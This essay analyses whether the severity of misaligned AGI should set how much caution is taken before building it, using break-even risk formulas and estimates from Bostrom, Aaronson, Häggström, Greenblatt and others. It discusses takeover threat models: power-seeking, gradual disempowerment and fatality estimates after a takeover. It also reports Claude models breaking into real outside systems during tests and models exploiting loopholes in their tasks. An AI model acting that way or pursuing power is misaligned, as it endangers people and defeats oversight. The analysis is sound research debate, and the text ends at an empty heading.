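# Whether the consequences of misaligned AGI should determine how much caution is warranted before building it

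## The decision and the quantities it depends on

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people. Several companies are trying to build both, and some of their own researchers think the result could escape human control and kill everyone. The policy question is how much caution that possibility warrants: whether to build AGI at all, how soon, and on what conditions. The severity of the worst outcome clearly matters, but people disagree about whether it settles the question.

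People who want to stop the development of AGI disagree about how likely disaster is. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares regard it as close to certain, and their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a global ban on advanced AI. At those odds, the case for stopping doesn't require a theory of how to weigh harm against benefit. The case is harder to make if the risk is much smaller, but some people would stop even then. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) reports their view that even a one-in-ten chance of annihilation would justify an indefinite moratorium. An Effective Altruism Forum essay, *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, makes a weaker demand at a lower threshold. It argues that urgent research and precautionary measures are warranted if there is a 1% chance that within a decade we develop technology we can't be confident humanity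 would survive.

Bostrom reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He compares building AGI to risky surgery for a heart patient who will die fairly soon without it, rather than to Russian roulette, as opponents of AGI often do. About 170,000 people die every day, many from diseases and ageing that a superintelligence might cure. In Bostrom's simplest model, launching it immediately raises the remaining life expectancy of people alive today as long as the chance of annihilation is below 97%. The model counts only people who already exist, and its conclusion depends heavily on how long they would live if all went well.

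### AGI and misalignment

Forecasters need a stricter test of AGI than "nearly all intellectual work". The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction). It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. In spring 2026 the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Those dates may well be too late, since the same experts expected the best model to complete software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours, with 80% reliability,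 by the end of 2026, and one model had already reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed in May.

An AGI is aligned if it pursues what its developers or humanity intend, and misaligned if it pursues other goals, against human interests where they conflict. A capable system might turn out misaligned because developers don't write its goals into it directly. They train it by rewarding behaviour they like, and more than one goal can produce the same good behaviour in the situations they tested. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, explains why such a mismatch could be so dangerous. Most goals are easier to reach with more resources and less interference, so a system that plans well has a reason to gain power and keep it, almost regardless of its goals. Unlike a melted-down reactor, a misaligned AGI might work against the people trying to contain the damage.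 Much milder failures have already happened. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's Claude models broke into real outside computer systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that the systems were real, but it found no attempt at concealment.

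### Three outcomes and a probability

Let A be the value if people build AGI and it is aligned, M the value if they build it and it is misaligned, and S the value of the status quo, in which nobody builds it. Let p be the probability that an AGI, once launched, is misaligned. The **payoff** is A − S, what an aligned AGI would add to the status quo. The **severity** is S − M, how much worse a misaligned outcome would be than the status quo.

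S takes into account that people will go on dying and that wars and pandemics remain possible. M is an average over outcomes that range from a loss of control that most people survive to human extinction. A is not necessarily high, because an AGI that does exactly what its developers intend is aligned in the sense used here even if they intend to seize power with it. That prospect lowers A without changing p. This worry is plausible. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a later survey of the same panel, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that two of today's eight largest democracies will become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progresses rapidly.

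Expected value combines these quantities by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. For example, a traveller can buy a flexible train ticket for $60 or a fixed one for $40. If the traveller's plans change, the fixed ticket is worthless and a new one costs $90, for a total of $130. With a 10% chance of a change, the fixed ticket costs 0.9 × $40 + 0.1 × $130 = $49 on average, so it is the better buy. With a 25% chance, it costs $62.50 on average, so the flexible ticket is the better buy, even though a change of plans would still bring the total to $130 with the fixed ticket.

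For AGI, building has the expected value (1 − p) × A + p × M, and not building has the value S. Subtract S from the first and the net gain from building is

(1 − p) × payoff − p × severity.

Payoff and severity affect whether the expected gain from building is positive only through their ratio, so the scale is arbitrary. If S is 0, A is 10 and M is −100, the bad outcome is ten times as far below the status quo as the good one is above it. At a 5% chance of misalignment, the expected gain from building is 9.5 − 5 = 4.5. At 10%, it is 9 − 10 = −1. The two options are equal at about 9%, which is the break-even risk. The next section derives a general formula for it.

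### What caution can mean

So far the choice has been between building AGI now and never building it. Caution, in the sense of any measure that gives up speed or benefit to lower the risk, takes more forms than that:

- Never building AGI. Even Yudkowsky and Soares may not want quite this. They propose a treaty of unlimited duration, but Bostrom notes that they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay.
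- Waiting, which means putting off the launch until further research has made it safer.
- Slowing down while continuing to build. After a series of misalignment incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing their reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to improve safety, according to the researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*.
- Testing before launch, and holding the system back if it fails. For many settings of the model, Bostrom would move quickly to AGI capability and then pause briefly before full deployment.
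- Limiting deployment, so that fewer people can use the system or it can do less. In June 2026 the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, that were already on release.

The right answer can differ from one of these to the next, even for someone who never changes their mind about the numbers. Keep the values above and suppose p is 10%. Building now is worth −1 and never building is worth 0, so a ban beats an immediate launch. Now suppose that a programme of tests would cut p to 5%, at a cost of 0.5 in delayed benefits. That option is worth 4.5 − 0.5 = 4, which is better than either. A person who asks only whether a 10% risk is acceptable would never find it. The reverse can happen too: if the tests cost 0.5 and left p where it was, they would turn a loss of 1 into a loss of 1.5. So the case for any particular measure rests on how much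 it lowers p and how much payoff it gives up, and a measure that does little for p gets no support from severity, however great. (How long to wait, when safety improves year by year, is a calculation of its own.)

### Probability estimates in late 2026

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade is above 10%. This estimate drew more attention than any other that year. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists it alongside other prominent people's estimates. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, has given 10–20% for human extinction, and Elon Musk has put the risk as high as 20%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given 25% for things going "really, really badly", which includes outcomes short of extinction. All of these are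 personal judgements, and none comes from a model that others could check.

Hubinger also called the risk from current models "low" and worried instead about systems that improve themselves, according to ZMINA's *Anthropic researcher puts risk of AI wiping out humanity at over 10%* (2026), which cites the BBC. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reached a similar view when it reviewed Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company's assessment of its own models. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July. But they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on safeguards or alignment training, and they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".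 Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. METR had much more access for its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which again found catastrophic risk from the July models low, but judged it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

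"Low" and "above 10%" don't contradict each other, because the first describes the models of July 2026 and the second describes a decade of stronger ones. METR's finding is little reassurance about AGI. If present models are safe mostly because they can't do very much, that reason weakens as models become more capable.

The broadest recent numbers come from the expert panel, which answered questions on catastrophe in May and June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity in the space of five years. The median expert's answers depended strongly on how fast AI advances before 2030:

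| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (a capable assistant to human workers) | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid (matches or surpasses the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks) | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The rapid scenario is the one that resembles AGI. Its 10% by 2100 looks similar to Hubinger's figure but is much less alarming, because it covers several more decades and includes outcomes with far fewer deaths.

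Older estimates were no closer together. Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5% in 2021, and at more than 10% a year later. (An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of what humanity's future could have been.) *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an exercise with 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The concerned group, all domain experts, gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptics, mainly superforecasters, gave 0.12%, more than a 160-fold difference. Such gaps last partly because, as Cotra points out, there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to take control.

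Almost none of these figures can be used directly as p, which is the chance of misalignment given that someone launches an AGI. A forecast for the next decade also includes the possibility that nobody does. If someone puts the chance of extinction within ten years at 10% and the chance of AGI in that time at 50%, their estimates imply a 20% chance of extinction given AGI, assuming that all of the danger comes from AGI.

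### The ambiguity of "p(doom)"

People who work on AI call numbers like these "p(doom)", the probability of doom. The term covers different events. Axios calls doom a catch-all that includes both people using AI to make biological weapons and systems escaping human control. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *On being wrong about AI*, gave about 2% in 2023 for the classic scenario in which a superintelligence with the wrong goal destroys humanity. He gave a much higher probability for an existential catastrophe in which AI plays some causal part, because he expected AI to soon have a part in nearly everything people do. Either number could be called a p(doom), and Aaronson asked readers who offered one to say which definition they meant.

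A further problem for a decision about AGI is that "doom" has a level of harm built into it, so a p(doom) is usually the chance of misalignment already multiplied by the chance that misalignment turns out very badly. Suppose a forecaster thinks an AGI has a 20% chance of being misaligned. In half of those cases everyone dies, which is worth −100 on the scale used above, and in the rest people lose control but live on in a poorer world, which is worth −20. The average value of a misaligned outcome is then −60, so severity is 60. If doom means extinction, this forecaster's p(doom) is 10%. The payoff is 10, as before.

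| Numbers in the formula | Calculation | Value of building |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of misalignment (20%), average severity (60) | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 60 | −4 |
| p(doom) (10%), average severity (60) | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 60 | +3 |
| p(doom) (10%), severity of extinction (100) | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 | −1 |

The top row is correct. The middle row counts severity twice, because the 10% already excludes the survivable outcomes but the average severity still includes them, which lowers it. This error makes a bad bet look like a good one. The bottom row treats the survivable outcomes as successes and credits them with the full payoff.

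Giving the probabilities separately avoids this problem. Carlsmith does so with a chain of premises, each assigned a probability conditional on the earlier ones, in which deployed systems seek power in unintended ways, this grows until it disempowers nearly all of humanity, and the disempowerment amounts to an existential catastrophe. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, made a similar distinction. He expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without more robust alignment, but says only that most people "could" die if that happens. A reader would estimate p from the first claim and M from the second.

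## The highest risk worth taking

Suppose people have a single chance to choose between building AGI now and never building it. Building has a positive expected gain if (1 − p) × payoff is larger than p × severity. The break-even risk is the value of p that makes the two equal. Collecting the terms in p gives payoff = p × (payoff + severity), so

break-even risk = payoff / (payoff + severity).

With the last section's values, a payoff of 10 and a severity of 100, the highest risk worth taking is 10/110, or about 9%. Building is a better bet than never building only if the risk is lower than that. The formula assumes that payoff and severity are both positive. No risk is worth taking if an aligned AGI would add nothing to the status quo, and any risk is worth taking if a misaligned one would be no worse than the status quo.

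At break-even, the odds of misalignment equal the payoff divided by the severity. A break-even risk of 1 in 11, for example, means odds of 1 to 10, or one misaligned outcome for every ten aligned ones. Doubling the severity halves those odds to 1 to 20, a risk of about 4.8%, and doubling the payoff as well brings them back to 1 to 10. The size of the stakes alone therefore doesn't determine the break-even risk, which stays the same if the possible loss and the possible gain are both multiplied by a thousand.

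How much a change in severity affects the break-even risk depends on how large severity already is relative to the payoff. When severity is much larger, the break-even risk is roughly payoff / severity, so making the bad outcome ten times worse cuts that risk almost tenfold. When the payoff is much larger, severity has little effect. With a payoff of 100 and a severity of 1, the break-even risk is 99%, and doubling the severity lowers it only to 98%.

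The mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, opens with a case at the other extreme. A taxi driver offers to jump the gap in an opening bridge, which would save five minutes but has a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. No sensible passenger would agree. If each person in the car has 40 years left to live, saving five minutes justifies a risk of death of at most about 1 in 4 million, and the jump is some 40,000 times riskier. Häggström compares this to an AI company deciding whether to release a new model, and argues that the much greater stakes make the duty of restraint even stronger. That follows only if the potential harm grows by more than the potential benefit. The jump is a terrible bet because five minutes is worth so little, and he grants that a new model might do vastly more good. His argument therefore depends on his further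 claim that the harm from a rogue AI would still be many orders of magnitude greater than the good the company hopes for.

### Bostrom's go/no-go model

Bostrom's simplest model measures every outcome in remaining years of life. Without superintelligence, the average person alive today has about 40 years left. Bostrom gets this by subtracting the median age of the world's population (a little over 30) from life expectancy at birth (roughly 73) and rounding. He supposes that if an aligned superintelligence is built, medicine will hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which is about 0.07% a year. At that constant rate, people would live another 1/0.0007, or about 1,400, years on average. If the launch goes wrong, everyone dies immediately.

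The payoff is then 1,360 years and the severity is 40, so the break-even risk is 1,360/1,400, or 97%. It is so high because the most anyone can lose in this model is the 40 years they already expected, while they stand to gain 34 times as much. The model doesn't count anything else that would be lost if everyone died.

The result holds up less well when the payoff is smaller. Bostrom also considers a case in which ageing remains unsolved and people get 60 years rather than 1,400, which reduces the payoff to 20 years and the break-even risk to 33%. He then considers life after AGI being better as well as longer. If each year after AGI is worth two of today's, the break-even risk rises from 33% to 67% in the 60-year case, but only from 97.1% to 98.6% in the 1,400-year case, because it was already close to 100%.

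Bostrom treats the misaligned outcome as no worse than death, but we can use his numbers to see what would change if it were worse. Someone might think it worse because it also prevents future generations from existing, or because people might survive in misery. Suppose this additional harm is as bad as each living person losing a further 1,400, 14,000 or 140,000 years of life. The first two rows below are Bostrom's, and the other four extend his model.

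| Years with aligned AGI | If AGI is misaligned | Payoff | Severity | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | Everyone dies | 1,360 | 40 | 97% |
| 60 | Everyone dies | 20 | 40 | 33% |
| 1,400 | As bad as losing a further 1,400 years | 1,360 | 1,440 | 49% |
| 1,400 | As bad as losing a further 14,000 years | 1,360 | 14,040 | 8.8% |
| 1,400 | As bad as losing a further 140,000 years | 1,360 | 140,040 | 1% |
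| 1,400 | Everyone survives and keeps their 40 years | 1,360 | 0 | 100% |

So a person can accept everything Bostrom assumes about the benefits of AGI and still refuse to run a risk above 1%, but only if they think a misaligned outcome is about 3,500 times as bad as the loss of everyone's remaining years. That view isn't extreme for somebody who cares about all the people who might otherwise live in the future, but it is hard to defend for somebody who cares only about people alive today, unless they expect survivors to suffer terribly.

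The bottom row matters for interpreting the 97%, which in Bostrom's paper is a limit on the probability that AI kills everyone, not on p, the probability of misalignment. He adds that the highest tolerable p could plausibly be as high as 100%, since it is far from certain that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everybody. For example, if it had a 50% chance of killing everyone and otherwise left people with their 40 years, the average severity would be 20 and the break-even value of p would be 98.6%. The break-even value would reach 100% only if misalignment left people no worse off on average than they are now. That could happen even if many people died, provided the survivors still got the longer lives.

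### Risky surgery and Russian roulette

Opponents of AGI have long compared building it to Russian roulette. Hunt and Yampolskiy write in *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette* (2023) that even the "safer AI" they think achievable would amount to playing with "a live round in almost every chamber". At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the computer scientist Stuart Russell called it "a total dereliction of duty" for governments to let private companies play Russian roulette with every human being on earth (Bove, 2026, *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*).

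Bostrom thinks these comparisons are misplaced. He uses the comparison of a heart patient who can expect to live only months longer. Bypass surgery might kill the patient on the operating table, but if it succeeds, they will have many more years in better health.

The two comparisons differ mainly in what happens to a person who declines the gamble. Someone who puts down the revolver walks away unharmed, so the roulette comparison assumes that the status quo is safe. Bostrom's comparison assumes that it is fatal, since his patient will soon die without surgery. Hunt and Yampolskiy say that there is "no hurry to develop superintelligence", which is true only if going without it does little harm. Bostrom replies by pointing to the number of people who die every day without it.

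The payoffs differ too. Russian roulette with one bullet in six chambers has a risk of about 17%. Going by life expectancy alone, a player with 40 years to live should be indifferent to that risk if surviving earned them another eight years, a fifth of what they could lose. The game is senseless because the winner gets nothing. Surgery isn't always worth having either. Raising life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400 is like raising a patient's from six months to seventeen and a half years. Raising it from 40 years to 60 is like raising the same patient's from six months to nine, and for that gain they should refuse any operation with more than a one-in-three chance of killing them.

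For people alive today, surgery is the better comparison, because they will all die under the status quo. It fits humanity as a whole less well, because new people are born as others die, and the species could last for a very long time without AGI. Bostrom does say that other powerful technologies also threaten civilization and that this danger seems likely to grow, but the 170,000 daily deaths are not evidence for that separate claim.

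### Aaronson's Faust parameter

Some people would rather state a limit directly than work it out from a payoff and a severity. Scott Aaronson, in *Should GPT exist?* (2023), calls this limit a person's "Faust parameter" and defines it as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept for everyone to learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions, so far as those can be answered. He confesses that his own "might be as high as 0.02", or 2%.

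Aaronson's main reason was curiosity. He imagined a language model that could prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, or explain what came before the Big Bang. (Answers that weaker systems can provide don't count towards the payoff of AGI, because we can get them without building it.) He was also pessimistic about climate change, war and the survival of liberal democracy, and wanted to see whether AI could help. He also thought that caution had backfired before. Activists who fought nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s believed they were saving the world, but by making it slow and expensive to build, they increased the use of fossil fuels. They overrated the status quo, and opponents of AGI could make the same mistake. But the episode is a poor guide to how much extinction risk to accept, because a reactor meltdown couldn't have killed everyone.

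Some readers took the 2% to be Aaronson's estimate of the danger. He corrected them in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, although his estimate of the chance that AI would be central to human extinction also happened to be about 2%. He thought the race to build generative AI had a similar or even higher chance of playing a central part in saving humanity, and he favoured going ahead "with extreme caution". If those two chances are equal, their effects on survival cancel out, and any other benefit is enough to justify building.

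One way to check a limit like this is to run the break-even formula backwards. A 2% limit means odds of 1 to 49, so a person who holds it thinks an existential catastrophe would be 49 times as bad as learning the answers would be good. Someone who thinks catastrophe would be worse than that should lower their limit. Bostrom's 97% implies that the loss is only a thirty-fourth of the gain. But his limit and Aaronson's aren't rival answers, because they weigh different things. Aaronson's definition counts only knowledge as a benefit, and Bostrom's simplest model counts only years of life. If Aaronson also counted a much longer life as a benefit, his limit should go up.

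Häggström treats the Faust parameter as a limit on AI development in general. He declines to name his own limit, saying only that it is far below the present risk, which he puts in double-digit percentages. He does consider a limit of one in a million. With eight billion people alive, that risk amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses" for a single product. But about 8,000 people already die every 70 minutes, and a model that prevented more than 8,000 deaths would reduce expected deaths overall. Häggström himself isn't prepared to forbid such a risk based on the calculation alone, because philosophers disagree about whether multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses is valid.

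### Why a limit for each release isn't enough

Häggström's more practical warning is against applying a Faust parameter to one model at a time. If a 2% risk is acceptable for one release of GPT, it would presumably be acceptable for the next, and for each new version of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. After a few dozen releases, he writes, humanity would more likely than not be extinct.

If each release has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, given that the earlier ones didn't, the chance of getting through 35 releases without a catastrophe is 0.98^35, or about 49%. The chance of a catastrophe is therefore about 51%. Five companies that each released two major models a year would reach 35 releases in three and a half years.

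| Releases at 2% each | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 5 | 10% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 20 | 33% |
| 35 | 51% |

This is an illustration rather than a forecast. Most releases so far have probably carried much less risk than 2%, because the models weren't capable enough to cause an existential catastrophe. The risks from different releases may also be linked. If they all depend on whether one training method works, a run of safe releases is some evidence that it does, so the next release seems less dangerous than the first did. That evidence is weaker if each new model is much more capable than the last.

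The mistake is to count the same payoff more than once. Aaronson would accept a 2% risk for all of the answers, but a single release would provide only some of them. If 35 releases each provided an equal share, the payoff from each would be a thirty-fifth of the total while the severity stayed the same. The break-even odds would then fall from 1:49 to 1:1,715, or a risk of about 0.06%. Running that risk 35 times adds up to about 2%, the total Aaronson would accept. A regulator applying such a limit would have to decide what it covers and then divide it among all the developers whose models could add to the risk.

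### What the formula leaves out

The formula compares building now with never building, but people who decline to build now can usually build later, whereas extinction can't be undone. This makes the highest risk worth taking today lower than the formula suggests. With the same payoff of 10 and severity of 100, if waiting ten years would reduce the risk to 2% but the delay would reduce the benefits by 1, waiting is worth 9.8 − 2 − 1 = 6.8. Building now is better only if the present risk is below about 2.9%, compared with 9% when the alternative was never to build. Bostrom's 97% also assumes that the alternative is never to build, and his timing models often recommend a delay at much lower risks.

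People also disagree about the values that go into the formula, and asking them what risks they would take doesn't easily settle the disagreement. Bostrom points out that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them immediately. Someone who valued every year equally would be indifferent. People's refusal suggests that they value later years less than earlier ones, and he builds this into his more elaborate models.

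Häggström goes much further in *Full speed ahead!* (2026), a reply to Bostrom. He guesses that most people wouldn't accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI apocalypse for the prospect of living to 1,000. He has no survey to support this, but if he is right, the formula implies that these people think the apocalypse at least 99 times as bad as the long life would be good. They might not care much about living for centuries, or they might care about a great deal besides their own survival. We can't tell which from their answers, because an apocalypse would kill everyone else too. The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit made a related objection in a comment on Bostrom's paper. He said that existing people want their children to be happy and don't want the world to end, and that a count of their own life-years misses both. Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences. He presents his model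 as one part of a fuller ethical view and says that it doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

A different choice of values can change the highest acceptable risk by more than an order of magnitude. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) weighs the danger of launching a superintelligence against the other existential risks humanity runs in the meantime. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of "a few percent" could turn out to be a rational gamble for humanity, though this is far below 97%. The model also implies that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept riskier gambles than that.

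It therefore matters who decides and who bears the risk. The formula adds up gains and losses without regard to whose they are, so it would even accept killing most people if the rest lived long enough. Age alone creates less drastic conflicts. If an aligned AGI would add 20 years to everyone's life, a person with 10 years left would break even at a risk of 67%, and a person with 70 years left at 22%. Bostrom similarly concludes that people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and should generally prefer an earlier launch than those who are comfortable and secure.

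The surgery comparison hides this conflict, since a patient takes the risk for their own benefit and can refuse. Kulveit complained that in Bostrom's version a social planner decides when to operate, without considering the patient's preferences. Bostrom replied that the patient presumably makes the final decision, and that an analysis of the trade-offs can inform it. But an AGI launch would be like a single operation on eight billion patients, and at a 40% risk some would gain while others would lose.

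## How bad a misaligned outcome would be

Severity here is an average over all the outcomes that might follow from misalignment, from a few bad decades to human extinction or something worse. People who agree on the probability of misalignment can therefore still disagree enormously about its severity. They disagree partly about facts, such as whether an AI that had seized power would kill people, and partly about values, such as whether extinction would be less bad if the AIs that replaced us had good lives.

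### Lasting harm without a takeover

In the mildest case, AGI does serious damage but never takes control. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, describes how this could happen in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026). He thinks current models show "bounded misalignment", meaning that when a model fails at a task, the failure is related to the task. The model might exploit a loophole in its instructions or break an obvious rule to finish, but it wouldn't pretend to do the task while secretly working towards an unrelated goal. The break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 fit this description, because the models were recklessly pursuing the tasks their testers had set.

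If misalignment stays bounded, developers can use one AI to monitor another without worrying that the two will collude. Barak doesn't think misalignment in current models is bounded merely because they can't plan. As evidence that they can, he cites an OpenAI model that refuted an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry, with reasoning so long that a summary of it took up 125 pages.

Bounded misalignment could still cause great harm in important enough settings. Barak guesses that if AGI turns out badly, the result will be a "hot mess" with no single cause. In his example, job losses turn the public against AI, and a terrorist attack using AI leads the US government to restrict new models to the laboratories and national security. Rumours about these hidden models spread after one or two of them act in the outside world without permission. China begins a secret programme of its own, and eventually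 one side strikes first because it thinks its lead is temporary. Only part of this harm comes from misalignment. Job losses and an arms race could also follow from an aligned AGI, in which case they would lower A rather than M.

Misalignment might not stay at this level. Barak can't rule out that more capable models will start to scheme, and he expects scheming to become harder to test for. He also expects misalignment either to grow or to shrink as AI systems help build their successors, because it would hold steady only by coincidence. If it shrinks, a misaligned AGI that sometimes cheats on its tasks but also cures most cancers could leave people better off than if nobody had built it, in which case the severity would be negative.

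### Losing control but surviving

AI systems wouldn't have to attack anyone to end up in charge. In *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same*, the researcher Katja Grace (2026) calls killing everyone "a pretty wild corner case" of using competence to get one's way. People usually gain influence by earning money, investing it, making alliances and persuading others. AI agents that did these things better than us could gradually acquire most of the world's wealth and power. Grace regards mass unemployment as the most visible part of this process, because people who can't compete for jobs are unlikely to keep winning in politics, and would then have only as much power as the AIs chose to give them.

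How bad human disempowerment would be depends on how the AIs treated people. A commenter on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* objects that "disempowerment" covers two very different futures. In one, humans receive less than 1% of world income but live well, and in the other they are poor and oppressed. The commenter expects the first and thinks it would be OK. It could be comfortable, since if the economy grew a thousandfold, 1% of it would be ten times today's total world income. But Barak doesn't consider a future under the control of AI good, even if people are materially well off. People would also have no way to object if the AIs later stopped providing for them.

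AIs might keep providing for people who had something to trade. Sceptics object that we don't trade with ants. Grace (2023) thinks ants could do plenty of useful work for us if we could tell them what we wanted, and an AI could talk to us. But she accepts that we would eventually be less useful to AI systems than ants could be to us, so trade might protect people only for a while. Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, expects trade to end abruptly, when an AI becomes able to rearrange a person's atoms into a better trading partner.

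Even if a misaligned AGI kept humanity in permanent, comfortable retirement, the outcome might be an existential catastrophe, because humanity would lose nearly everything it could have done with the rest of the universe. Yudkowsky and Soares write that confining humanity to a "terrarium" would be a cosmic tragedy. People who count all future lives would see this loss as nearly as bad as extinction, while people who count only those already alive might not see the outcome as bad at all.

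### Whether a takeover would kill everyone

Yudkowsky and Soares expect a misaligned superintelligence to kill everyone, even if it doesn't hate us. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares said that when AIs use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". He argues that an AI completely indifferent to people would have a reason to burn the biosphere for fuel, whatever its goal. If it also enclosed the sun to capture its energy, the Earth would freeze. The AI could use the Earth's material in addition to the far larger supply elsewhere in the solar system. It would also have a reason to get rid of people, because a species that has built one superintelligence might build a rival.

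In a comment replying to Soares, Paul Christiano said he thought a takeover had roughly a 50% chance of killing billions of people, but that Soares had explained the reasons poorly. He guessed that by killing us an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of the resources it could eventually have, mostly because it could expand sooner. Keeping the Earth habitable might delay its industrial expansion by about a month, and a small part of the universe would move out of reach in that time. A trillionth of humanity's own resources is about $100 a year, and we spend much more than that on things we barely care about. So even a faint preference for or against keeping people alive could determine whether the AI kills them.

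Soares answered that his post was only about AIs with no such preference. He thinks that making an AI care about us even a tiny bit is almost as hard as aligning it completely. Christiano found this overconfident, because he could see many ways for an AI to end up caring a little about the civilization that created it. He was more worried that people might die because warring AIs seized resources that people need, or that a relatively weak AI might kill people because it couldn't otherwise be sure of winning.

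In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt estimates how likely these possibilities are, assuming that misaligned AIs have already seized effectively all power. He thinks it is 85% likely that the AIs have at least a small motive to spare people, perhaps because they care about us or because they expect a reward from somebody who does, such as aliens they meet later. He also includes "acausal trade", in which two parties who can never communicate each do what the other wants because they predict that the other will do the same. He gives a 20% chance that a small motive isn't enough, perhaps because the AIs are impatient or are racing one another, which leaves a chance of about 70% that a small motive exists and is enough. After allowing for stronger motives and for AIs that don't want to expand quickly, he reaches the estimates in the top row below,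 and then adds two other causes of death.

| Cause of death | Chance of extinction | Deaths more broadly |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion makes the Earth uninhabitable | 15% | 25% chance that a high proportion of people die |
| AIs kill people to gain or keep power | 5% | About 25% of people die on average |
| AIs want to kill people, or to alter them beyond recognition | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |

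The middle row assumes that industrial expansion hasn't already killed everyone. Greenblatt puts the overall chance of extinction at about 25%. If humanity survives, he expects about 35% of people to die, so on average about half of everyone alive would die (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35). He described the notes as "pretty low-effort", and in a later comment he raised the chance that industrial expansion would kill more than half of humanity to about 35%.

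An AI that cared slightly about human survival might not give up even a small share of its resources for it. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes pointed out that someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents doesn't spend 1% of their fruit budget on apples, but buys only peaches. A billionth of the reachable universe could be a whole galaxy, and an AI that would like people to survive might like a galaxy more. Greenblatt replied that humans don't treat others this way. He thinks even fairly utilitarian people wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. He finds it plausible that AIs would show the same kind of restraint, while his critics think it is peculiar to humans. Nobody has observed a mind facing such a choice, so the evidence doesn't strongly favour either side.

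Yudkowsky and Soares have a different objection in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their book. They argue that "caring about us in the right way is a narrow target." An AI might be willing to spend resources on humanity's survival and still not want humanity as it is. They compare this to conservationists who want to preserve nature but would happily remove the mosquitoes that kill children. The AI might preserve people only after editing them to suit its own tastes. Greenblatt wouldn't call this survival either, because he counts people as dead if an AI turns them into someone extremely different without their informed consent, but he thinks an AI is unlikely to want to do that.

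Sparing people would take few resources, but that does little to protect them during the takeover. An AI that might still lose has to weigh the benefit of sparing people against the risk of losing everything. Greenblatt takes some comfort from human coups, which usually kill only a small fraction of a country's people. Several commenters replied that a coup leader wants a population to govern and foreign countries to trade with, and an AI may need neither. Another reply to Greenblatt argues that a takeover is unlikely to kill around half of humanity. It draws a comparison with airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, while about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. Similarly, humanity might stop an AI early or fail to stop it at all, and an AI strong enough to defeat all resistance could easily go on to kill the survivors. On this view, the expected death toll after a takeover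 is about 89% of humanity.

These disagreements have a limited effect on the break-even risk. Suppose the payoff is 10, everyone's death is worth −100, and survivors are no worse off than they are now. If a takeover kills 90% of people on average, severity is 90 and the break-even risk is 10%. If it kills 25%, severity is 25 and the break-even risk is 29%. The break-even risk differs almost threefold between these cases, but estimates of the probability of catastrophe differ by far more. Greenblatt and Christiano both say the exact death toll shouldn't make much difference to what we do about AI.

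### Whether AIs would be worthy successors

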